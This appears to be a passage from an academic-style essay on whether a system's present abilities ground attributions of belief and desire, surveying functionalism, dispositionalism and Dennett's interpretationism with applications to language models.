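# Can a system's present abilities ground the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions?

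## What it means to attribute a belief or a goal to a system

People explain behavior by citing beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain. A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, and a chess player may say that a computer opponent intends to trade queens. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *intentional states*, meaning mental states that are about something. An *attribution* is the claim that a given system has a given intentional state. Philosophers disagree about what must hold for an attribution to be true. One answer is that a system has beliefs and goals if it can presently do the right sorts of things, regardless of its material or its past.

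An intentional state is a state that is about something; "intentional" here does not mean "deliberate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is one intentional state among many, alongside hopes, fears and judgments. What a state is about is its *content*, which a that-clause usually gives. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. The content is that Jospin is a Socialist, and belief is Ava's attitude to it. Her neighbour might hope or fear the same thing.

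An attitude can be about something that doesn't exist, as when a reader admires Sherlock Holmes, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists. Ava can also believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, though both are names for the planet Venus. So to attribute a belief or a goal to a system is to claim more than that it responds to some object. It is also to specify how the system takes things to be, and the system can be wrong about them.

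Sentences and pictures also have contents. A printed forecast is about tomorrow's rain, but the paper it is printed on has no beliefs. The same distinction applies to language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as assistants or agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the words have content. The overview finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

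### Truth, evidence and usefulness

A dispute about whether a machine believes something often combines three questions: what counts as evidence of the belief, what makes the attribution true, and whether the attribution is useful. These questions are easier to separate in medicine. Fever and aching limbs are good evidence of influenza, but infection with the virus makes the diagnosis true, and either can occur without the other. A condition that makes an attribution true, as infection does here, is a *constitutive criterion*. A doctor may also find it useful to treat a patient as infected before the test comes back, but that usefulness doesn't establish whether the patient has the virus.

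In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. The hardest case for his view is a program whose complete listing is available, since anyone could in principle work out its behaviour by simulation without mentioning belief. McCarthy argued that attributing beliefs is still useful here because the simulation may be a billion times too slow, people may be unable to observe the program's state at a given moment, and a programmer can sometimes trace a fault by reasoning about which belief is false before looking at the code. He classed all these reasons as epistemological, as ways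 of coping with limits on what people can find out. They are good reasons to talk of belief, but they don't settle whether the attributions are true.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that language models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Interpretationists hold that a system has the intentional states that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reports that Chalmers's definition of a quasi-belief is word for word the interpretationist definition of belief. Chalmers, however, offers it only as a stipulation about a new word. Someone can therefore say that the model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without deciding whether Claude believes anything.

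Even where there is a fact about what a system believes, it can be hard to establish. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examined how researchers measure a model's credences, or degrees of confidence. One method is to ask the same question many times. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the researchers infer a confidence of about 95%. But the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary more but does not change the network's weights, where any credence would presumably reside. The spread at an arbitrary setting therefore cannot be the credence itself. Keeling and Street allow that using the temperature from training may remove the distortion, but they find no positive account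 of why the spread should track confidence even then. They consider it "plausible" but unproven that the credences exist at all.

Some philosophers deliberately link what makes a belief attribution true to the evidence for it. Many interpretationists, for example, treat a good enough interpretation as more than a sign of belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take from William Child a distinction between two claims. The first is that believing consists in being interpretable as a believer. The second, weaker claim is that all and only believers are interpretable in that way. Only the first supplies a constitutive criterion for belief.

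### From behaviourism to functionalism

For part of the twentieth century, behaviourists held that having a mental state consists in having certain behavioural dispositions, so an attribution is true if the system tends to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) distinguishes two versions of this view. Logical behaviourists claimed that "Amelia is thirsty" means something like "if someone offers Amelia water, then, all things being equal, she will drink it". Scientific behaviourists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner tried to explain behaviour by lawlike tendencies alone, whatever mental words mean. Both versions had advantages, since anyone can observe drinking, which makes it easy to see how children learn the word "thirsty", and psychology no longer has to posit a little interpreter inside the head whose own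 intelligence would need explaining.

The problem with "all things being equal" is that every exception it covers involves another mental state. A thirsty Amelia will leave the glass alone if she believes it holds bleach, or if she wants to keep a fast. Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, makes the same point with an ice-cream cone, which nobody will reach for if they think it is a tube of axle grease. Laboratory experimenters also relied on a mental state, hunger, when they kept their rats at a fraction of normal body weight, though their theory had no place for it. Hilary Putnam added the cases of perfect actors, who feel pain but have lost every tendency to show it, and pretenders, who have all the tendencies but no pain. Pain is a felt state, however, and it is less obvious that anyone could have every disposition of a believer and lack the belief. The objection about bleach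 and fasting applies directly to beliefs and desires.

Functionalists keep the behaviourist's inputs and outputs but put inner states between them. On their view, a mental state is the state it is because of its *functional role*, the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, outputs and other states. A behaviourist would describe Amelia's desire for a drink as a list of conditionals, such as that she drinks if she is offered water and stoops to a fountain if she is led past one. A functionalist would describe it as an inner state that is caused by hours without water and ended by drinking. This state causes her to reach for a glass if she believes it holds water, or to form an intention to go to the kitchen if she believes there is a tap there. A stronger desire to fast can stop her from acting on it, even though she still wants a drink.

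For functionalists, unlike behaviourists, a want causes behaviour such as reaching, and does so only in combination with other mental states. The logical behaviourist Gilbert Ryle had compared mental states to the brittleness of glass, which on his account is just the fact that the glass breaks easily. Under functionalism, two systems can match in every response and still differ in their mental states, because different inner arrangements can produce the same responses. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a behaviourist would therefore attribute a desire to some possible systems to which a functionalist would not.

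This looks circular, since wanting figures in the account of believing and believing in the account of wanting. David Lewis removed the circle with a device he adapted from Frank Ramsey: write down the whole theory, replace each mental word with a variable, and define all the states together. For a toy theory of thirst the result is:

*x* wants a drink if and only if there are states P and Q such that lack of water causes P, light from a glass of water causes Q, P and Q together cause swallowing, and *x* is in P.

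The right-hand side contains no mental words. The toy version is also far too easy to satisfy. Block imagines a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that would meet an equally simple definition of pain. Functionalists reply that the true theory has many more clauses, and they expect that nothing mindless could satisfy them all.

The definition doesn't mention neurons either, and functionalists count this among its chief merits. Block describes a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime. In its resting state, a nickel produces no drink and moves the machine into a second state, where another nickel produces a Coke and moves it back. Gears, circuits or almost anything else could serve as the two states, as long as they have these relations to each other and to the coins. No functionalist thinks the machine wants a nickel, because the claim concerns vastly more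 complex systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* contrasts a diamond, which has to be carbon, with a mousetrap, which can be anything that can catch or kill mice. If mental states are like mousetraps, they are *multiply realisable*, meaning that different physical states can play the same role in different creatures. Putnam's example was the octopus, which surely feels pain and has a brain very unlike a mammal's.

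*Against Coercion* (2026) extends this reasoning to machines, arguing that an AI has mental states if its capacities are functionally identical to human ones and its internal states play the same causal role as ours. A demonstration of what a system can do is evidence only about the first condition.

Functionalists also disagree about which theory should supply the roles. Analytic functionalists use common sense, meaning the platitudes about belief and desire that everyone who has the concepts already knows, such as that people who want a drink and believe there is water in the glass tend to reach for it. Psychofunctionalists use the best scientific psychology, which may include processes unknown to common sense, such as the decay of memory traces under stress. The choice matters for machines and animals. Common-sense roles are broad, and critics charge that they let in too much, a fault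 Block calls liberalism. His example of a mindless thing that might satisfy them is the economy of Bolivia. Scientific roles drawn from human beings are narrow and may exclude a creature that has beliefs and desires but whose memory works differently, a fault he calls chauvinism. Some also worry that a science too far from common sense would no longer be about belief at all. An argument from abilities is most likely to succeed with the common-sense roles, because people ordinarily attribute beliefs and desires based on what they see people and animals do.

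### The thesis

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question from whether it has conscious experiences, such as the feel of a dry throat. Some philosophers accept functionalism for belief but reject it for sensation. Keeling and Street observe that this is not ad hoc, since Jerry Fodor applied his computational theory only to attitudes such as belief and desire. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness. They suggest that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they had experiences.

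Some philosophers disagree and tie belief or desire to experience. Eric Schwitzgebel counts tendencies to have certain experiences as part of believing, so an unconscious system with all the other tendencies would be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without experiences has no desires. The alien example will not persuade a convinced opponent, who can reply that the aliens' behavior is as much evidence of experience as of belief. Still, the majority view is enough reason to discuss a system's beliefs and goals without first having a theory of consciousness.

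Three abilities make good test cases: planning (working out steps towards a goal before taking them), searching for a proof (trying lines of argument until one reaches the statement to be proved), and designing a game (devising rules for others to play by). It is natural to describe all three in terms of belief and desire. A planner, for example, seems to want an outcome and to have beliefs about what would bring it about. The thesis is that any system that has such abilities now thereby has some intentional states, whatever it is made of and however it originated.

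The thesis that a system's present abilities ground the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions is a claim about what makes such attributions true. Abilities more often enter the debate as evidence. Keeling and Street consider the argument that a language model that can navigate a simulated space by text commands, and then describe the space, must have degrees of confidence about it, because they best explain the ability. They call the argument too quick, since a grasp of statistical patterns in language might explain the ability equally well. The thesis doesn't offer an explanation of this kind, so a rival explanation refutes it only by also showing that the system never had the ability. Sometimes a rival explanation does show this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model may pass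 a test because the answers were in its training data, then fail when someone rewords the questions. The thesis concerns what the system is able to do, and a test score may not measure this accurately.

The claim is limited to "some" states because others plainly need more than present abilities. Block imagines a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate can do whatever the man can do, but it does not remember a bar mitzvah, because it never had one. It is much less clear whether the duplicate could still want a drink or believe that there is water in the glass.

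The thesis is also bolder than functionalism. A functionalist requires the right inner states, causing one another in the right way, and would ask how a system produced a plan before attributing a goal to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. To attribute goals without examining a system's inner workings, a defender of the thesis must hold either that nothing could plan, prove or invent without the right inner organisation, or that the organisation does not matter as long as the ability is real.

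## Belief and desire as patterns of disposition

Dispositionalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, because it tends to dissolve in water. Similarly, a person can believe that Paris is in France while asleep. If belief resembles solubility, a system's inner workings matter only because they give it its dispositions. Dispositionalism therefore fits well with the thesis that present abilities ground attributions.

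In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) defended a view of this kind against what he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", the doctrine that words such as "believe" and "intend" refer to private episodes behind a person's behaviour. He traced this doctrine to Descartes and compared its followers to a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is, as if it were another building. The University is just the way these places are organised. Ryle thought it a similar mistake to watch a clown tumbling wittily and infer a second, hidden performance in his head.

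Ryle didn't think a single performance was enough either. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises that imply it, and nobody calls the parrot logical. On his account, a boy knows the rules of chess if he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can't state the rules. A beginner might move a knight correctly by chance, but he wouldn't do these other things.

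A belief shows itself in many ways, unlike the solubility of sugar, which shows itself only when the sugar dissolves. Ryle's example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. None of these responses alone is the belief, and a skater too proud to warn anyone may still have it. Schwitzgebel (2000) takes Ryle's example as a forerunner of his own theory in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*.

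Ryle's list is open-ended, and it gives no rule for deciding what belongs on it. Robert Stalnaker supplied one in 1984 with a pair of definitions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. Slightly reworded, they are:

- A person desires that P if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if her beliefs were true.
- A person believes that P if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true.

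The clauses about true beliefs allow for mistakes. A commuter who runs to an empty platform still wants to catch the train, because running there would have got him onto it if his beliefs had been true. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a similar definition of belief in 1990. On her account, someone believes that a state of affairs obtains if and only if, given suitable circumstances and his desires and needs, he is disposed to act as if it did.

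None of these definitions mentions language, consciousness or inner organisation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Stalnaker and Marcus would have to accept that even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, has beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. They apply the same reasoning to language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory and use that memory to form plans. One such agent, in a simulated village, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. These actions would tend to bring about a successful party if the agent's beliefs about the village were true. But this reasoning assumes that the sentences in the agent's memory are beliefs, and we can confirm that under Stalnaker's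 definition only if we assume that the agent has desires.

### The circle between belief and desire

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both pressed this difficulty in 1957, against the behaviourists. Their objection generalises the cases of the thirsty woman who suspects bleach or is keeping a fast. It has four premises:

1. To define a belief by dispositions to behave, one must say what a person with that belief is disposed to do.
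2. What a belief disposes a person to do depends on what she desires.
3. To define a desire by dispositions to behave, one must say what a person with that desire is disposed to do.
4. What a desire disposes a person to do depends on what she believes.

The definition of belief therefore has to mention desire, and the definition of desire has to mention belief, so neither explains its subject in terms of behaviour alone. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second premise. Gene believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Chisholm's example supports the fourth premise as well. Geronimo believes that his aunt's train will arrive in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to pick her up, and only if his beliefs about the way there are roughly right.

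Stalnaker's two definitions are still circular. Suppose Gene opens the left-hand cupboard. He may want coffee and believe the coffee is there, or want tea and believe the tea is there. Either way, his action would satisfy his desire if his belief were true, so the definitions fit both descriptions. Watching him longer helps, but may not settle which description is right. If he puts back a packet of tea, that counts against his wanting tea, unless he believes the packet is empty.

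The objection works only against those who hope to define mental states without using mental words. A dispositionalist can accept all four premises and give up on such a definition, as Schwitzgebel does. David Lewis still wanted one, so he replaced the mental words with variables, as in the toy theory of thirst.

### Defining the two together

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains his method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before, but they understand them from the story as names for whoever did these things. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they have to conclude that these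 three are X, Y and Z. The story describes each conspirator partly by his dealings with the others, but the guests can still understand the names because they already understand all the other words, such as "attic" and "lead pipe".

For Lewis, common-sense psychology works like the detective's story, and names of mental states work like X, Y and Z. The story consists of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another. A miniature version with one belief, one desire and one action might read:

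Rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that it is raining. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry. Together, the belief and the desire tend to make a person who is going out take an umbrella, but neither tends to do so alone.

Now put *x* for "the belief that it is raining" and *y* for "the desire to stay dry", and add that there are such states. The result is the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory:

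There are states *x* and *y* such that rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause *x*, a recent soaking tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make a person who is going out take an umbrella, though neither does alone.

In symbols this is ∃*x*∃*y* T[*x*, *y*], where T[*x*, *y*] stands for everything after "such that" and no longer contains any mental words. The belief that it is raining is the first member of the pair of states that satisfies T, and the desire to stay dry is the second. Gene, who likes to sing in the rain, is in the first state but not the second, so he counts as believing that it is raining even though he leaves his umbrella at home.

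Lewis also requires that only one pair of states satisfy the theory, which is why the miniature needs its clauses about rain and soaking. Without them, the theory would be only that *x* and *y* together lead people to take umbrellas. That would remain true if the two states changed places, so nothing would determine which was the belief. On Lewis's account, the words would then pick out nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" picks out nothing because Mars has two moons. The states' typical causes determine which is which. According to Schwitzgebel, David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, two other functionalists, answered Chisholm's objection in the same way, by appealing to mental states' typical causes and effects on one another as well as their effects on behaviour.

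The full theory would be enormous but finite. Lewis treats believing as a single relation between people and propositions, as temperature is a relation between objects and numbers, rather than positing a separate state for every possible belief. One platitude can therefore cover all beliefs. People can still have beliefs even if one of the platitudes is false, since Lewis requires only that most of them be true.

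This solution means that a belief is no longer a mere disposition. Calling a glass brittle doesn't specify what makes it break, whereas attributing a belief, on Lewis's account, means claiming that there is a state with certain causes, which combines with other states to produce action. A device might take an umbrella on all the right occasions without containing two states that combine in the way the Ramsey sentence requires. It would have the behavioural dispositions, but neither the belief nor the desire. If this account is right, the device's success with umbrellas is only evidence that it has the belief and the desire.

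Lewis's definitions also make the mental terms "stand or fall together", so if nothing in a system plays the role of desire, nothing in it is a belief either. This is a problem for the view that a machine knows a great deal but wants nothing. Common-sense psychology also includes platitudes about toothache, which a machine may not satisfy at all. Lewis allows a theory's terms to name states that come near enough to satisfying it, but he admits that this nearness is hard to analyse. He therefore gives no definite answer about a system that has states like belief and desire but little else of human psychology.

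### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel avoids these commitments by asking a more modest question: when is it right to say of a particular person that she believes that P? In answering it, he freely mentions her other beliefs and desires. Each belief, on his account, has a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge contains dispositions of three kinds:

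- *behavioural* dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest;
- *cognitive* dispositions, which lead to other mental states, such as the conclusion that there is beer in the house;
- *phenomenal* dispositions, which lead to conscious experiences, such as surprise on opening the fridge and finding no beer.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Joe may believe that he has beer but be too stingy to offer his guest any. If his speaking would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against the belief either. But if Joe says that there is no beer, and he is not lying, under threat or confused by the question, he probably doesn't realise that it is there. Schwitzgebel considers a general test, on which a deviation from the stereotype is excused if the person would match it again once the special circumstances had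 passed. He concedes that this adds nothing of substance to the phrase "all else being equal". In the end he relies on practised judgement, as he says scientists do when they hold that rivers erode the outer bank of a bend and don't treat a frozen river as a counterexample.

Because a match can be partial, some people are in between believing something and not believing it. Ellen studied Spanish at school and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to men. Geraldine denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and criticises a friend whose daughter takes drugs, but she grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. It would be wrong to describe either woman as moderately confident. Geraldine is sure of one thing in some situations and sure of the opposite in others. Schwitzgebel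 holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes. Whether to call it belief depends on why we are asking. We can say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to predict how well she will speak. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute his claim that such cases favour dispositionalism over its rivals.

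Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends the account to desires, intentions, loves and fears, and compares them all to personality traits. Being an extravert means enjoying parties, talking a lot, taking the lead in company and so on, whatever in the brain causes this. He then imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about taking loads of it home and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when they get some. People would say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold before learning anything about their biology. Conversely, a future brain scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But Andi says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her otherwise, so she doesn't seem to believe the stored sentence.

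In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls the general position *superficialism*. Superficialists about belief hold that readily observable facts, not deeper facts about neurons or low-level processing, wholly determine what someone believes. Schwitzgebel counts both behaviour and actual and potential experiences among the surface facts. Representationalists disagree because they think believing something is having an inner representation with that content, used in the right way.

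Schwitzgebel's practical argument is that people care about the surface. If Trina and Jordan had the same dispositions but very different inner architectures, and philosophers reserved "believes" for Trina and coined "schmelieves" for Jordan, people would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. They would use it more than either of the others, because they seldom know the architecture of a new acquaintance. He suggests that "believes" had this third word's meaning all along, or should have.

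One might object that people act *because* of their beliefs, so a belief must be an inner cause. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. So the use of "because" doesn't establish that beliefs are inner causes. But the example doesn't show that ordinary speakers think of belief as they think of fragility, and Schwitzgebel accepts that their ideas about belief partly conflict. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks that people do have stored inner causes in mind when they speak of beliefs, and that the concept needs revising if there are none.

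### Whether belief requires experience

The aliens in the molybdenum example have feelings, so the example supports the view that having beliefs and desires doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but not that it is independent of experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositionalist theory *wide* if it includes phenomenal dispositions and *narrow* if it does not. Stalnaker's and Marcus's theories are narrow, while Schwitzgebel's is wide.

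Schwitzgebel argues for including experience with the example of a woman who says that plaid dungarees are hideous, refuses to wear them and thinks less of friends who do, but feels a secret delight whenever she sees a pair. Most people would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. People also ask what a friend believes partly because they want to know what she is thinking and feeling. These are good reasons to count contrary feelings against a belief, but weaker reasons to require feelings of some kind, since a system with no experiences has no secret delight to conflict with its behaviour. Schwitzgebel himself expects intuitions to diverge about what philosophers call zombies, beings that act like people but have no experience.

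He also appeals to experience to answer objections about perfect actors and paralysed people, who lack the usual behaviour but still have the inner life. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that narrow dispositionalists can answer these objections too by appealing to cognitive dispositions, since a person who cannot move can still draw conclusions from what she believes. They also find it conceivable that an agent could act purely out of duty, on a desire whose satisfaction gives it no pleasure.

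A more radical argument is that all intentional states, dispositional or not, depend on consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, names John Searle as its best-known proponent. On Searle's view, a man who doesn't know that water is H2O can want water without wanting H2O. Whatever he does to get one also gets him the other, and Searle holds that no facts about behaviour or neurons could determine which he wants. When the man thinks about it consciously, however, he is aware of it as water. Searle concludes that an unconscious state can have a definite content only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it.

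A dispositionalist can answer that the two desires do go with different dispositions. The man says yes if someone offers him water and looks blank if someone offers him H2O. Searle anticipated this reply and responded that we must then ask what the man means by "water", which behaviour leaves just as open. His argument therefore depends on the strong claim that no pattern of dispositions, however rich, could fix what a thought or a word is about. Dispositionalists reject that claim, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to deny beliefs to every system that could never be conscious, whatever it can do.

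Shevlin gives a different reason for setting consciousness aside. Psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and motives, and they explain insect behaviour in psychological terms without assuming that insects are conscious. This shows that researchers can study such states without settling questions about consciousness. It does not refute Searle's position, however, because people with unconscious motives are conscious beings who might become aware of them.

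### Belief without the conscious part

Schwitzgebel expects no early agreement on whether machines are conscious, but he thinks that people will need a way to talk about what machines are disposed to do. He therefore defines *belief\** (pronounced with the asterisk, at least by the careful) as belief without the phenomenal dispositions. A language model has a belief\* that P if:

- it consistently affirms P when someone asks;
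- it often brings P up where P is relevant to what it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, or anything that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs\*, and rarely professes ignorance of them;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these tendencies stay fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it named iron, counted up to atomic number 27 and called that iron too, then settled on cobalt, the right answer. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He judged that the models had no belief\* on either matter, but that they might well have the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France, which they affirmed steadily and used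 in drawing conclusions. Both models are now long out of date, and experiments would have to show whether their successors are steadier. The verdicts still illustrate the method, which is to consider one proposition at a time. The same system can have a belief\* about one proposition and not about another.

Robots make the language of belief harder to avoid. In Schwitzgebel's example, a nursing robot has left some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. It is natural to say that the robot went to the drawer because it thought the pills were still there. The robot is disposed to move about in a world it shares with people. A theorist who requires such dispositions for belief would deny beliefs to any language model that only produces text, but could grant them to the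 robot.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will tire of pronouncing the asterisk and that "believe" will gradually come to mean what "believe\*" means now. "Robots believe things" would then be true because the word had changed, even if robots had not. In the present sense of "believe", an unconscious robot would still be a borderline believer at best.

Shevlin proposes a more thorough revision, on which belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. He separates deep mental concepts, which apply only if the right mechanism is at work, from shallow ones, which do not depend much on mechanism. Mental imagery is a deep concept. About 4% of people report having little or none, yet they perform accurately on tasks that usually call for it, such as rotating an object in the mind. Psychologists say these people manage without imagery, not that they have imagery of another kind. Shevlin thinks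 belief and desire are relatively shallow, because people often attribute them from long-standing patterns of behaviour. A friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming believes that eating meat is wrong, whatever mechanism is responsible.

Even among humans, beliefs vary a great deal. Religious convictions are emotional and tied to a person's identity, whereas a belief about where one left one's glasses is easily formed and dropped. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit the idea into their wider view of the world. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions lie partway between belief and imagination. Shevlin therefore recommends describing a state by how responsive it is to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, how much emotion it carries, and possibly other features.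 A chess computer's states are useful only for playing chess, whereas a language model's states cover almost every subject people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. However, they seem to carry no emotion, and what a model picks up in one conversation is often gone in the next.

Schwitzgebel also allows for degrees, but he measures every case against a stereotype that people formed by dealing with one another. Shevlin's dimensions let us say how a language model differs from both a person and a chess computer without treating it as a defective version of the person. Shevlin does not say how far along each dimension a state must be before the plain statement "it believes that P" is true, and often writes of "belief-like" states instead. If Ellen's case is a guide, whether it is true may depend on what the speaker wants to know, so the same model could believe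 something for the purposes of a quiz but not for the purposes of a conversation the next day.

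## Attributing states by the best interpretation of what a system does

Whereas Schwitzgebel considers one proposition at a time, interpretationists begin with everything a system does and look for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of it. They assign beliefs and desires together, so it isn't a problem for them that each can be identified only given the other. They hold that a good enough interpretation makes its attributions true.

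The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of, as a cook does when she foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as an agent, in four steps:

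1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a woman playing against a chess program leaves her knight where the program can take it, but the program would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. She can't trace the currents in the chip, and reading the code would take her weeks, so she assumes that the program is rational. It has the position and the rules, so it ought to believe that taking the knight will lose the rook. Its purpose is to win, so it ought to want to keep the rook. She predicts that it will leave the knight alone. She may be wrong if the program doesn't look far enough ahead. Often several moves are about equally good, and then she can't predict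 which one it will choose. But Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so she can still rule out most of the others.

In the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute as beliefs all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A guest at a party could easily work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but he has no interest in it and so no belief about it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man in a bar may falsely believe that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The interpreter likewise starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when its behaviour forces her to.

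In *True Believers*, Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in large volume is a believer in the fullest sense, with whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. This makes predictive success a constitutive criterion of being a believer. It goes further than the notion of an intentional system that Stich (2011) discusses in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, which requires only that the stance be useful. On that notion, some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not they have thoughts or desires.

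### Whether the beliefs are fictions

If talk of beliefs is justified by how well it helps people predict behavior, beliefs may seem to be convenient fictions. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need to treat people as believers, just as an engineer does not need to treat a thermostat as one. It would seem to follow that people have beliefs only relative to observers who cannot predict their behavior from physics.

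Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. People describe this pattern by saying that the broker wants the shares. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter.

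*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) explains what makes a pattern real. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can reproduce it, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". If the dots are random, no message shorter than the full list can reproduce them. On Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, so whether it exists doesn't depend on whether anyone notices it or wants it to be there.

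He applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a single rule about how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so in principle an arrangement of about ten trillion cells could play chess against itself. One could predict its future by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. But someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by working out the best move for White. The chess description saves an enormous amount of work, even though nothing in the grid is hidden and the rule covers everything that happens. Predicting this way is also riskier, because stray cells may drift in and wreck the arrangement mid-game.

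This is a good reply to the charge of fiction, but it shows only that the patterns are real. A critic can accept that and still deny that having a belief consists in displaying such a pattern. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's definition "too interpretivist", since it makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. He asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that the pattern is a pattern of beliefs only if matching structures in the brain produce it.

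### Charity and rationality

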